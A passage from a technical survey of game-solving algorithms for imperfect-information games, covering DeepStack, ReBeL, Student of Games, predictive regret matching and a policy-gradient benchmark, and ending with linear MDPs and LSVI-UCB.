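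Their two theorems cover only a single bell curve. The first proves convergence to a unique solution if the penalty is strong enough, but this solution need not be a Nash equilibrium. The second applies to games that have an equilibrium without randomisation, and bounds the exploitability after repeated moves of the magnet by $\tfrac12(M_1+M_2)\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest permitted spread and $M_1$ and $M_2$ measure how sharply payoffs curve. The theorems do not extend to mixtures, which the program uses because poker requires randomised play.

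### Doing without the reference policy

A moving reference introduces two settings that are hard to choose, the strength of the penalty and the time between moves. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid both with a classical model from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics:

$$\dot\pi(a)=[u(a)-\bar u]_+-\pi(a)\sum_b\,[u(b)-\bar u]_+ .$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero, as in regret matching. Each action gains probability according to how much better it does than the average, even if the player never uses it. In zero-sum matrix games these dynamics converge to an equilibrium without regularisation. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that kept changing, these dynamics stayed closer to the equilibrium than regularised dynamics, which oscillated.

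Noise is the weak point, because clipping turns it into bias. If all actions are equally good, random errors make some look better than average, and clipping keeps only those. The strategies therefore end up in a region around the equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. With three actions and errors of standard deviation 0.1, the theorem's bound on what a player can gain by deviating is still about 0.59. The extension to game trees uses counterfactual values, and estimating these from ordinary sampled games requires importance weights.

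Meng, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Solving Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, instead use a regulariser to stop approximation errors from building up. Neural versions of CFR estimate regrets from their own past strategies, so an error in one round affects all later updates. In this algorithm, the regulariser depends only on the opponent's past play. The player finds each new strategy by solving a fresh single-agent problem, in which it tries to do well against the opponent's average strategy while staying as random as possible. An error in solving that problem does not carry over into the player's later updates.

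The bound therefore contains the solution error $E$ only once, but this error does not vanish with more iterations. The preprint claims that the rest of the bound shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\log T}/T^{2/3}$, but its main proposition includes a term of order $T^{-1/3}$, so it supports only the slower rate. In Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and goofspiel, the algorithm was less exploitable than the other neural methods that learn from sampled games. It still needs a separate network for the average strategy, because the guarantee does not cover the last iterate.

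## Networks around a table: DeepStack, ReBeL and learned predictions

The algorithms so far represent regrets or strategies with a network, so the network's errors enter every update. Another family keeps regret matching in an exact table and uses a network only where its errors have a limited effect. Some of these algorithms search the part of the game in the table and use the network to estimate the value of play beyond it. Others use the network to predict the next round's regrets.

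### Solving one decision at a time

Heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player game with bets of any size, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Abstraction shrank the game to about $10^{14}$, but the resulting programs had large weaknesses. Researchers tested four of them against local best response, an opponent that uses a program's action probabilities to look for a good immediate reply. Each program could lose more than three big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by always folding.

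*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) computes its strategy during play instead of solving the whole game. Whenever the program has to act, it builds a small game tree from the current public state (the face-up cards and the bets so far), solves it with tabular CFR, plays one action and discards the strategy. It keeps only two lists: its own range (the probability that it holds each possible hand, given how it has played) and, for each hand the opponent might hold, the value the opponent could expect under the previous solution.

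The second list protects the program in the next solve, which is a gadget game where the opponent can leave with any hand and receive its listed value. If a new strategy gave some hand more than its listed value, the opponent would keep playing with that hand, so CFR learns to avoid such strategies. Apart from approximation errors, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, and the program doesn't need to know how the opponent actually plays.

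The rest of a hand is still too large to solve, so the tree stops after a limited number of actions, and a neural network estimates the values where it stops. Stopping after four actions leaves at most $10^{17}$ decision points. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces this to about $10^7$, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds.

### Why the network needs beliefs

In chess, a position has one value under perfect play, so a search can stop at any position and use that value. With hidden information, the value also depends on how the players got there. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. Player one moves first, in secret. At equilibrium, both players choose rock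 and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%.

Against that equilibrium, each of player one's moves is worth zero. A search that stopped after the first move and used these values would rate all three moves equally and might always play rock, which loses a point to paper. The values become useful once they depend on player one's probabilities. If player one chooses uniformly, player two's best reply is rock. Against rock, player one's rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2. Regret matching on these payoffs shifts probability away from scissors, as it should.

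The network therefore takes a public belief state as input, which combines the public information with a probability distribution over each player's possible private information. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment. Each player receives one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with every possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. If both strategies are common knowledge, this game is strategically the same as ordinary play, but neither player has private information. Its state consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, and has a unique value.

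*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two mistakes in choosing a value network's input. The public history alone has no well-defined value, and a player's private card is information that the opponent cannot act on. DeepStack's network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand of each player. CFR changes the ranges in every iteration, so DeepStack has to query the network again each time.

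### DeepStack's theorem

Suppose the network's values are off by less than $\epsilon$ and the program runs $T$ iterations of CFR for each decision. The theorem of Moravčík and colleagues bounds exploitability by

$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. A longer version in their supplement shows what these constants contain. After $d$ re-solving steps, the bound is

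$$(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon+(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $j$ is the number of subtrees that the search cuts off, and $k$ is the payoff range times the number of information sets in the search tree times $\sqrt{|A|}$. The error $\epsilon$ is summed over all the hands a player might hold. With $10^7$ information sets, four actions and 1,000 iterations, $k/\sqrt T$ is about 600,000 times the payoff range, so the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for an actual program.

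DeepStack's bound still has a better form than Deep CFR's. The table sums the payoffs it receives without error, so the right-angle argument for regret matching holds for those payoffs, and an error of $\epsilon$ in them adds at most a proportional amount to the regret each round. In Deep CFR the error is in the accumulated regrets, so its floor depends on the square root of the error. Ignoring constants, a prediction error of 0.0001 leaves a floor of 0.0001 for DeepStack and 0.01 for Deep CFR. DeepStack's floor also includes errors only from the subtrees at the edge of the search, not from every information set in the game.

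DeepStack departs from the theorem in two ways. It considers only a few bet sizes, which voids the guarantee, as Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also requires the second list to contain what a perfect opponent could achieve, but DeepStack uses the values from its own self-play. Those values worked at least as well in preliminary tests on smaller games, though there is no proof for them.

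Moravčík and colleagues trained the main network on ten million random situations after the fourth public card, which took over 175 processor-core years to solve. DeepStack then played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a correction for luck, almost ten times what professionals regard as a large margin. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Local best response, a test that can find weaknesses but not rule them out, lost over 350 thousandths per hand to DeepStack. The same test had found severe weaknesses in every abstraction-based program.

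### ReBeL: learning the values by self-play

DeepStack learned from random beliefs, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Their algorithm, ReBeL, trains its network on belief states that its own search produces. From the current belief state, it solves a depth-limited tree with CFR, using the network to estimate values at the edge of the tree. It averages the root values over all iterations and uses the result as a training example. It then picks a random iteration, follows that iteration's strategies to the edge of the tree (with some exploration by one player), and repeats the search from there until the game ends.

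Choosing a random iteration also trains the network on the beliefs that arise in the middle of a CFR run, where the search will query it. It also solves a problem during play. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, CFR might give player one a strategy of 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. If player two took these as its beliefs and solved its own decision, it would always play paper, and an opponent who knew this would always play scissors. Taking the beliefs from a random iteration instead varies player two's reply, and the average of its replies is close to the equilibrium. This method needs no table of opponent values to constrain the search.

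Two theorems support the method. The first replaces the network with an idealised memory that returns the latest value stored for each belief state. The memory's error is at most $C/\sqrt T$ for every belief state that could come up in play. For play with a value function whose error is at most $\delta$, the second theorem gives a bound of the same form as DeepStack's, $\delta C_1+C_2/\sqrt T$. (The paper prints an additional factor $\delta$ in the second term, which must be a slip, since perfect values ($\delta=0$) would then guarantee an exact equilibrium after one iteration of CFR.) Neither theorem shows that a real network trained by gradient descent reaches a small $\delta$.

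In a simplified hold'em game in which betting starts only after the fourth public card, ReBeL's exploitability matched that of about 125 iterations of tabular CFR on the full game. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful in this game. In liar's dice with one six-sided die each, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.024, against 0.002 for tabular CFR with the same number of iterations, so using a network still reduced accuracy where a full table was feasible. In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Generating the training data used up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each.

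### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It starts with a small search tree instead of one of fixed depth, and alternates between CFR updates and simulations that add the next relevant positions, like those in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It keeps DeepStack's lists for safe re-solving but learns its values by self-play.

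Their theorem writes out the constants. With $D$ re-solving steps, at most $F$ positions at the edge of the tree and at most $N$ information states inside it, exploitability is at most

$$(5D+2)\Bigl(F\epsilon+N\,U\sqrt{\tfrac{|A|}{T}}\Bigr),$$

where $U$ is the largest difference in value between two strategies. For ten re-solving steps and 1,000 edge positions, keeping the first term below 0.1 requires an error under about $2\times10^{-6}$. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the game. Schmid and colleagues also argue that training converges to the right values, by induction from the end of the game, but only with an exponentially large memory that stores every query exactly.

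Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand (with a margin of 3). In the board game Scotland Yard, where detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive, it won 55% of its games against the best earlier program, using 400 simulations per move to that program's 10 million. In chess it was stronger than an older version of the engine Stockfish running on four threads with one second per move. In Go it won two of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues attribute the gap to CFR being less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden.

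The basic design is still in use. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) splits each CFR iteration into seven stages, so that a GPU evaluates all the edge positions in one batch while the CPU works on the rest. With five CPU threads and one GPU on a desktop-class machine, an iteration takes 47 to 54 milliseconds on a no-limit hold'em tree with over a billion positions. This is about 3.3 times as fast as the single-threaded version and allows roughly a hundred iterations in five seconds. More iterations shrink only the $1/\sqrt T$ term, not the network's error.

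### Predicting the next regret

A network can also speed up regret matching itself. Predictive regret matching, introduced by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, adds a guess $p_t$ of the coming round's regrets to the accumulated totals before choosing a strategy:

$$x_t(a)\;\propto\;\max\bigl(R_{t-1}(a)+p_t(a),\,0\bigr).$$

The usual prediction is that the next round's regrets will equal the last round's. The rock-paper-scissors learner had regret totals of (0, 2, 1) after a round whose regrets were (1, 2, 0). Adding these gives (1, 4, 1), so it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock and scissors one sixth of the time each. If the opponent plays rock again, this earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 for ordinary regret matching.

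The regret is at most

$$R_T\le\sqrt{2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert r_t-p_t\rVert_2^2}\,,$$

where $r_t$ holds the actual regrets of round $t$. The proof treats regret matching as a standard optimisation algorithm with a step size $\eta$, applied to an auxiliary problem. Writing $S$ for the sum of squared prediction errors, that algorithm has a regret of at most $1/(2\eta)+\eta S$. The step size turns out not to affect the strategy the learner plays, so the bound holds for every $\eta$ at once, and the best choice gives $\sqrt{2S}$.

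Perfect guesses would make the regret zero. If every guess lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ and no regret in a single round exceeds the payoff range $\Delta$, the total regret is at most $(\Delta+\alpha)\sqrt{2|A|T}$. With $\alpha=2\Delta$, this bound is three times what it would be without guesses. The average regret still falls toward zero like $1/\sqrt T$, because the algorithm corrects the table's totals with the true regrets after each round.

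Farina and colleagues combined this idea with the resets of regret matching plus. In tests on 18 games, the combined algorithm converged faster than earlier variants of CFR on all but two poker games, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Repeating the last regrets works well in self-play, where the opponent changes little between rounds.

### Training the predictor

Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues (2023), in *Learning not to Regret*, replaced the simple guess with the output of a recurrent network, a type of network that carries a memory from round to round. It takes the latest payoffs, the accumulated regrets and a description of the situation, such as the cards and beliefs. They trained it on many similar games by running 64 rounds on each and adjusting the weights to lower the final regret. The output is bounded, so the worst-case guarantee applies to any game, including ones unlike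 the training games. (Their printed proof leaves out the square on the prediction error, which changes the constant but not the growth with $T$.)

The test used the last betting round of hold'em, against an opponent who always replied optimally. The network chose the strategy only for the first decision, and 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant computed the rest. Regret matching took 615 steps to reduce exploitability to 0.02, while the learned predictor took 118. In one minute, the predictor reached an exploitability that regret matching took about 26 minutes to reach. Training took two days.

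The training objective for that setting does not carry over to self-play. If each learner trains as though the other's current strategy were fixed, the strategies cycle. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the network to reduce both players' regrets in every round, using a gradient that accounts for the opponent's reaction. The network also processes all information sets together, whereas CFR treats each one separately. The table shows the average number of steps each method needed on river poker, a last betting round with 24,696 information sets.

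| Target exploitability | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ | Learned predictions | Network chooses strategy directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 44 | 41 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 73 | 71 | 44 | more than 512 |

The last column shows a network that doesn't use regret matching and therefore has no guarantee. It was the fastest at first but then stopped improving, possibly because its strategy stayed poor at some information sets.

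The learned predictor's advantage in number of steps shrinks as the target gets stricter, and each of its steps takes about 30 milliseconds instead of 10, so it was slower overall in this experiment. It could be faster if every step also required a large value network. With an additional 100 milliseconds per step, it would reach 0.1 in 2.7 seconds, compared with 3.6 for CFR+, and both would take almost the same time to reach 0.05.

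The network's predictions were no more accurate than the simple ones, which does not support the theorem's suggestion that learned predictions help by being accurate. Regret matching uses only the proportions between totals, so many different predictions give the same strategy, and training can find predictions that lead to good play without matching the next regrets. The guarantee holds however accurate the predictions are, but the speed-up is an empirical result for one family of games. On random 3×3 matrix games, after training on variants of rock-paper-scissors, the 2023 predictor still beat regret matching, while the self-play version converged more slowly than the untrained algorithms.

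### What these designs require

Searching with a value network requires a list of everything a player might be hiding. The list is short in hold'em, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements of the pieces for a network to take a probability for each one as input. Brown and colleagues name Recon Chess, in which players see little of each other's moves, as another game ReBeL cannot handle. Schmid and colleagues suggest sampling possible positions instead of listing them, but their theorem does not cover this. The Stratego program Ataraxos uses sampling, and test-time policy-gradient search also does without the table.

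Learned predictions require a table for the entire game being solved and similar games for training, but not beliefs as input. Sychrovský and colleagues propose using them inside a search, in place of the current update rule in Student of Games. However, they consider training impractical for much larger games or longer runs, and a DeepStack search tree has about 400 times as many information sets as river poker.

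## Seven algorithms compared by exact exploitability

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that learn from sampled games by computing exact exploitability in five games. The policy gradient methods produced less exploitable strategies than the methods built on CFR and fictitious play, even though those methods have older convergence proofs and plain policy gradient can cycle forever.

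### The policy gradient hypothesis

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that ordinary deep reinforcement learning methods already do what magnetic mirror descent does: raise the expected payoff, regularise the policy and limit the size of each step. The most widely used is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games, and $\hat A$ the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises

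$$\min\bigl(r\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\bigr)$$

plus a bonus for entropy. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an action with probability 0.20 and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.22, so the clip does the work of the penalty on step size. The entropy bonus does the work of the magnet, since

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,\text{uniform})=\log|A|-\text{entropy}(p).$$

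The policy gradient hypothesis is therefore that, with proper tuning, policy gradient methods of this type do at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, CFR or double oracle (described below) in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, when none of the methods uses a simulator. The hypothesis does not cover self-play with default settings.

### Why earlier evidence was weak

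Most of the earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues surveyed computed exact exploitability only in Leduc hold'em or other tiny games, the largest being a version of liar's dice with 24,576 information sets. In games this small, a network meets each situation repeatedly, so it mostly has to learn a few hundred mixtures of actions precisely. In a large game, it has to play sensibly in situations it has never seen.

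For large games, researchers mostly evaluated algorithms through matches. When information is hidden, match results can be circular. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock, yet both are maximally exploitable. Researchers also chose different opponents for each paper, so results from different papers were not comparable.

### Five games and a fast best response

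The benchmark consists of liar's dice and four board games on 3×3 boards. In liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making ever higher claims about all four dice, such as "two fours", until one of them challenges the last claim. There are 20 possible claims, so there are $2^{20}$ rising sequences of claims. With 15 distinguishable rolls for each sequence, the game has 15.7 million information sets.

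The other games are phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, where players cannot see each other's pieces. In hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board and the other tries to connect the left and right. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules but loses the turn in the "abrupt" version.

| Game | States | Information sets | Value for player one |
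|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Payoffs run from −1 to 1, and Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the sum of a perfect opponent's winnings in the two seats. A value of 1 means losing every game to that opponent. In dark hex, player one has a fixed plan that always wins, so player two's strategy doesn't affect exploitability, which equals the probability that a perfect opponent beats player one. The game therefore mostly tests whether an algorithm can find a winning plan rather than whether it can randomise well.

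To compute exploitability, the released package, exp-a-spiel, represents both strategies in sequence form, as vectors $x$ and $y$, so that the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$ for a payoff matrix $A$. A best response to $y$ needs only the vector $Ay$ and one backward pass through the player's own decisions. The package generates the entries of $A$ as needed instead of storing them, and divides the 81 possible pairs of opening moves among processor threads. On a 24-core server, a best response took 11 seconds in liar's dice and 27 or 47 seconds in the board games. The general routine in the OpenSpiel library ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

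The package also contains tabular solvers, which show what the proofs are worth when a table is available. After 512 iterations, they reached these exploitabilities:

| Game | CFR | Discounted CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.030 | 0.0010 | 0.193 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.102 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.287 |

Fictitious play was slow even though it computed its best responses exactly. A deep learning version has to train a network for every best response, so it can compute far fewer of them.

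### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues call three of the seven algorithms generic policy gradient methods: PPO; phasic policy gradient (PPG), which alternates PPO updates with phases of extra training for the value function; and magnetic mirror descent, which they implemented by adding one penalty term to PPO. The other four are R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play, ESCHER and policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

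PSRO is the deep learning form of double oracle. It keeps a population of strategies, computes an equilibrium of the small game in which players choose among them, and trains a new best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is the correct even mixture. In larger games, the population may have to become very large before its equilibrium is correct.

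For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 configurations, multiplying most default settings by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained each configuration with three random seeds for ten million steps. They then retrained the best five with ten fresh seeds, because the top configuration out of 50 usually owes part of its score to luck. The two stages took 7,000 runs and over 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 CPU hours per run. All algorithms used networks with three layers of 512 units.

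### What the runs showed

PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability, with roughly equal results. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play matched or nearly matched them in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. The ranking was similar when the algorithms played against each other.

PSRO did well only in dark hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium and others with the same settings did not. Its median exploitability was 1.00 in both versions of dark hex and 0.99 in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe. Training each best response for much longer made PSRO's better runs worse. In abrupt dark hex, the best tenth of configurations reached 0.75 or lower with the shorter training and 0.93 or lower with the longer training.

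The winners were still far from equilibrium. In a check against earlier results, magnetic mirror descent had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. These estimates came from playing against a trained opponent, so a perfect opponent might win more. Tabular CFR was about ten times closer to equilibrium in phantom tic-tac-toe. However, each CFR iteration covers the whole game, while ten million steps can visit at most one in 2,000 of the game's states.

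Low entropy bonuses probably explain much of PPO's earlier reputation. Seven popular software libraries set the bonus's coefficient between 0 and 0.01 by default, but the best average results came from coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. With a bonus this large, PPO is close to magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet, which has been proved to converge when values are exact. The experiment therefore supports choosing regularisation over averaging more than it supports doing without theory.

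The search also slightly favored the policy gradient methods. Their default entropy coefficient was 0.05, a value from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, because Rudolph and colleagues had found that larger entropy bonuses gave much better policies. Neural fictitious self-play started from settings for Leduc hold'em. However, the search range included PPO's usual coefficient of 0.01, and ESCHER started from its own published settings for phantom tic-tac-toe.

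### Why ESCHER's ranking reversed

In the original matches that McAleer and colleagues ran, ESCHER did as well as or better than DREAM and neural fictitious self-play, but they included no policy gradient method. Measuring exploitability instead of match results cannot fully explain ESCHER's poor results in the benchmark, because it also did badly in the benchmark's matches.

The opponents differed, though. McAleer and colleagues ran their own version of neural fictitious self-play with the same settings for phantom tic-tac-toe and both sizes of dark hex, while the benchmark tried 50 configurations in each game. ESCHER's win over the weaker version is little evidence of how it would do against a well-tuned one.

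The step budget may also have hurt ESCHER. With its default settings, each iteration plays at least 1,000 games to learn regrets and another 1,000 to learn values. If a game takes about ten moves, ten million steps allow at most 500 iterations, each sampling only a tiny part of the game. Rudolph and colleagues attribute ESCHER's weak results to the poor coverage of its uniform sampling policy. They did not test this explanation separately, and their runs do not show whether ESCHER would catch up with a larger budget. Preliminary experiments suggested that all seven algorithms were still improving after ten million steps.

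Sokota, who co-developed magnetic mirror descent, and Farina, who co-wrote the ESCHER paper, both worked on the benchmark, so personal allegiance does not explain the result either.

### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say their results do not establish their hypothesis. In four of their five games, players place hidden pieces on a 3×3 board. They tested only one algorithm from each of the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families, although dozens of variants exist. Good settings may lie outside the range they searched, and they did not tune choices such as the type of optimiser.

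The gap is most serious for CFR, because ESCHER is the only CFR method in the benchmark. Deep CFR needs a simulator, so the hypothesis does not cover it, but it does cover DREAM, which the benchmark leaves out. ESCHER's failure is evidence about only one way of avoiding importance weights, and the regret networks of other CFR methods might do better.

Work on neural CFR has reported the opposite ranking. Xu and colleagues compared their discounted algorithms with two older policy gradient methods, which reached an exploitability of 0.01 in Kuhn poker but did poorly in more complex games. They did not test PPO or magnetic mirror descent. Each line of work has thus beaten an old or doubtful version of the other's methods, and neither paper compares the 2025 discounted algorithms with a well-tuned PPO on the benchmark games.

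Some later authors have also read too much into the benchmark. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) left CFR methods out of their experiments in *NashPG* on the grounds that the benchmark had shown model-free CFR to be weaker than R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent. But the CFR methods they discuss include DREAM, which the benchmark did not test.

### Later results on the same games

Yu and colleagues helped explain why R-NaD lagged. Their algorithm, NashPG, also moves its reference policy from time to time, but it puts the penalty in PPO's objective, whereas R-NaD changes the rewards and learns with NeuRD. NashPG's exploitability was usually lower than that of magnetic mirror descent in games that included abrupt dark hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. They also tested R-NaD with PPO in place of NeuRD. This could make R-NaD worse in the smallest games, but it closed most of the gap in the larger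 ones. R-NaD's weakness in the larger games therefore seems to come from its update rule rather than its moving reference.

Yu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method gets strictly closer to equilibrium whenever it moves the reference. The proof assumes that every round is solved exactly and that an equilibrium gives every complete plan a positive probability. They state that NashPG itself has no guarantee.

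Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found a source of noise in PPO that matters more in games than in single-agent tasks. PPO usually estimates an action's advantage from what happens later in the sampled game and a learned value for each state. In matching pennies at equilibrium, the true advantage of heads for the first player is 0, but the result is +1 or −1 depending on the second player's coin. The estimate varies with that result even if every state value is exact. In a single-agent task this noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more deterministic, but players at an equilibrium often have to keep randomising.

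Their remedy is a network that values each action using the full position, including hidden information. The estimator subtracts the predicted value of the action that the second player happened to choose, which gives exactly 0 in matching pennies. In the estimator's basic form, the gradient is correct on average even if the network is wrong, as with DREAM's baseline. Its error is smaller than PPO's once the network is accurate enough. On liar's dice and the two abrupt board games, exploitability was at least 15% lower than for tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, with about 5% more computation.

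Those tuned versions already beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues, though part of the improvement may come from extra training. They trained on about 4.1 million games per run, roughly four times the one million games that ten million steps provide at ten moves per game. The new method has no convergence theorem for neural networks. In no-limit hold'em, it won 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot without using search, with an uncertainty of 19 thousandths.

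The ranking of the policy gradient methods differs in other games. For *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý ran R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent without the learned simulator as baselines, then trained new opponents to exploit them. In 13-card goofspiel, the opponents' combined winnings from both seats were 0.36 against R-NaD and 0.73 against magnetic mirror descent. In Battleship, magnetic mirror descent did slightly better, with 1.02 compared with 1.16 for R-NaD, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Magnetic mirror descent used the same settings in every game, so more tuning might have improved its result in goofspiel.

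The five games also barely test how the algorithms handle useless actions. An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over all actions, including terrible ones. *EMAgnet* (2026) replaces the uniform magnet with a moving average of the network's past weights. In three small games, this method was competitive with the baselines or slightly better. *EMAgnet* also tests modified versions of these games that let players forfeit at every decision, for a larger loss than the worst ordinary one. The averaged network had the lowest final exploitability in all three modified games.

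The five games are also short, so they don't show problems that grow with the number of decisions. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) lengthens a game by making the player walk across a grid, at each decision, to the square for the chosen action. A player who runs out of time on any other square forfeits. For every information set, the program calculates the probability that the policy ends on each square. These probabilities form a mixed strategy for the original game with forfeits added, and a best-response calculation gives the exact exploitability of that strategy. The extra computation is proportional to the number of information sets, grid cells and time steps, and was orders of magnitude smaller than the computation used for training.

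## Linear features: LSVI-UCB and the lower bounds

The remaining cases concern a single agent exploring an MDP. The tabular bonus depends on the visit count $N(s,a)$, so it doesn't help when the MDP is so large that the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Experience then has to carry over between states. The simplest approach with a proof describes each state-action pair by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assumes that the environment is linear in them.

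### Linear MDPs

An MDP is linear if, at every step $h$,

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle .$$

The agent knows the features but not the weights $\theta_h$ or the vectors $\mu_h(s')$, one for each possible next state. For example, if an action's features are positive and add up to one, they are the weights in a mixture of $d$ hidden distributions over next states. Suppose there are two such distributions, and the agent can expect 10 more points after the first and 4 after the second. After an action with features (0.7, 0.3), it can then expect 8.2. The agent doesn't know the 10 and the 4, but these are only two numbers however many states there are, and every transition gives evidence about them. A tabular MDP is also a linear MDP, with a separate feature for each state-action pair, so $d=SA$.

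Value-based learning works backwards through an episode by Bellman backups. A backup takes a value estimate $V$ for the next step and computes the expected reward plus the expected next value. In a linear MDP,

$$r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\Bigl\langle\phi(s,a),\;\theta_h+\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\mu_h(s')\Bigr\rangle .$$

The second vector in the bracket does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so the backup of any function $V$ is linear in the features, even if $V$ itself is not. The action values of every policy are therefore linear.

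Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition. It requires that backing up any linear action-value function, with the best action taken at the next state, gives another linear function. Without it, a linear regression on backed-up values can be wrong even with unlimited data, because its target may not be linear, and the error carries into the regression for the previous step.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a partial converse. In an MDP with finitely many states, if every state has two actions with different features and backups of linear functions are linear under every policy, then the transitions must be linear. If two policies differ only in state $x$, and a linear function gives their two actions there values differing by 1, then the function's backups under the two policies differ by exactly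 $P_h(x\mid s,a)$. This difference is linear because both backups are.

### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), was the first for linear MDPs with both a polynomial running time and a polynomial sample requirement that needed no simulator. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it collects its past transitions and labels each one with the reward plus the current estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the next state's value. It then fits weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights:

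$$\Lambda_h=I+\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^{\top},\qquad \hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\bigl(r_\tau+\hat V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)\bigr).$$

The sums run over earlier episodes $\tau$. The estimated action value is the prediction plus a bonus, capped at the largest possible return:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Bigl\{\langle\phi(s,a),\hat w_h\rangle+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Bigr\}.$$

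The agent takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and $\hat V_h(s)$ is that highest value.

The bonus generalises the visit count. With one feature per state-action pair, $\Lambda_h$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $N(s,a)+1$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$. In general, the inverse of $\phi^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$ is the effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$. Suppose the agent has seen features (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) three times, so that $\Lambda_h$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. The bonuses for these features are $0.1\beta$ and $0.5\beta$. An action with features (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has never tried, has about six effective observations and a bonus of $0.40\beta$.

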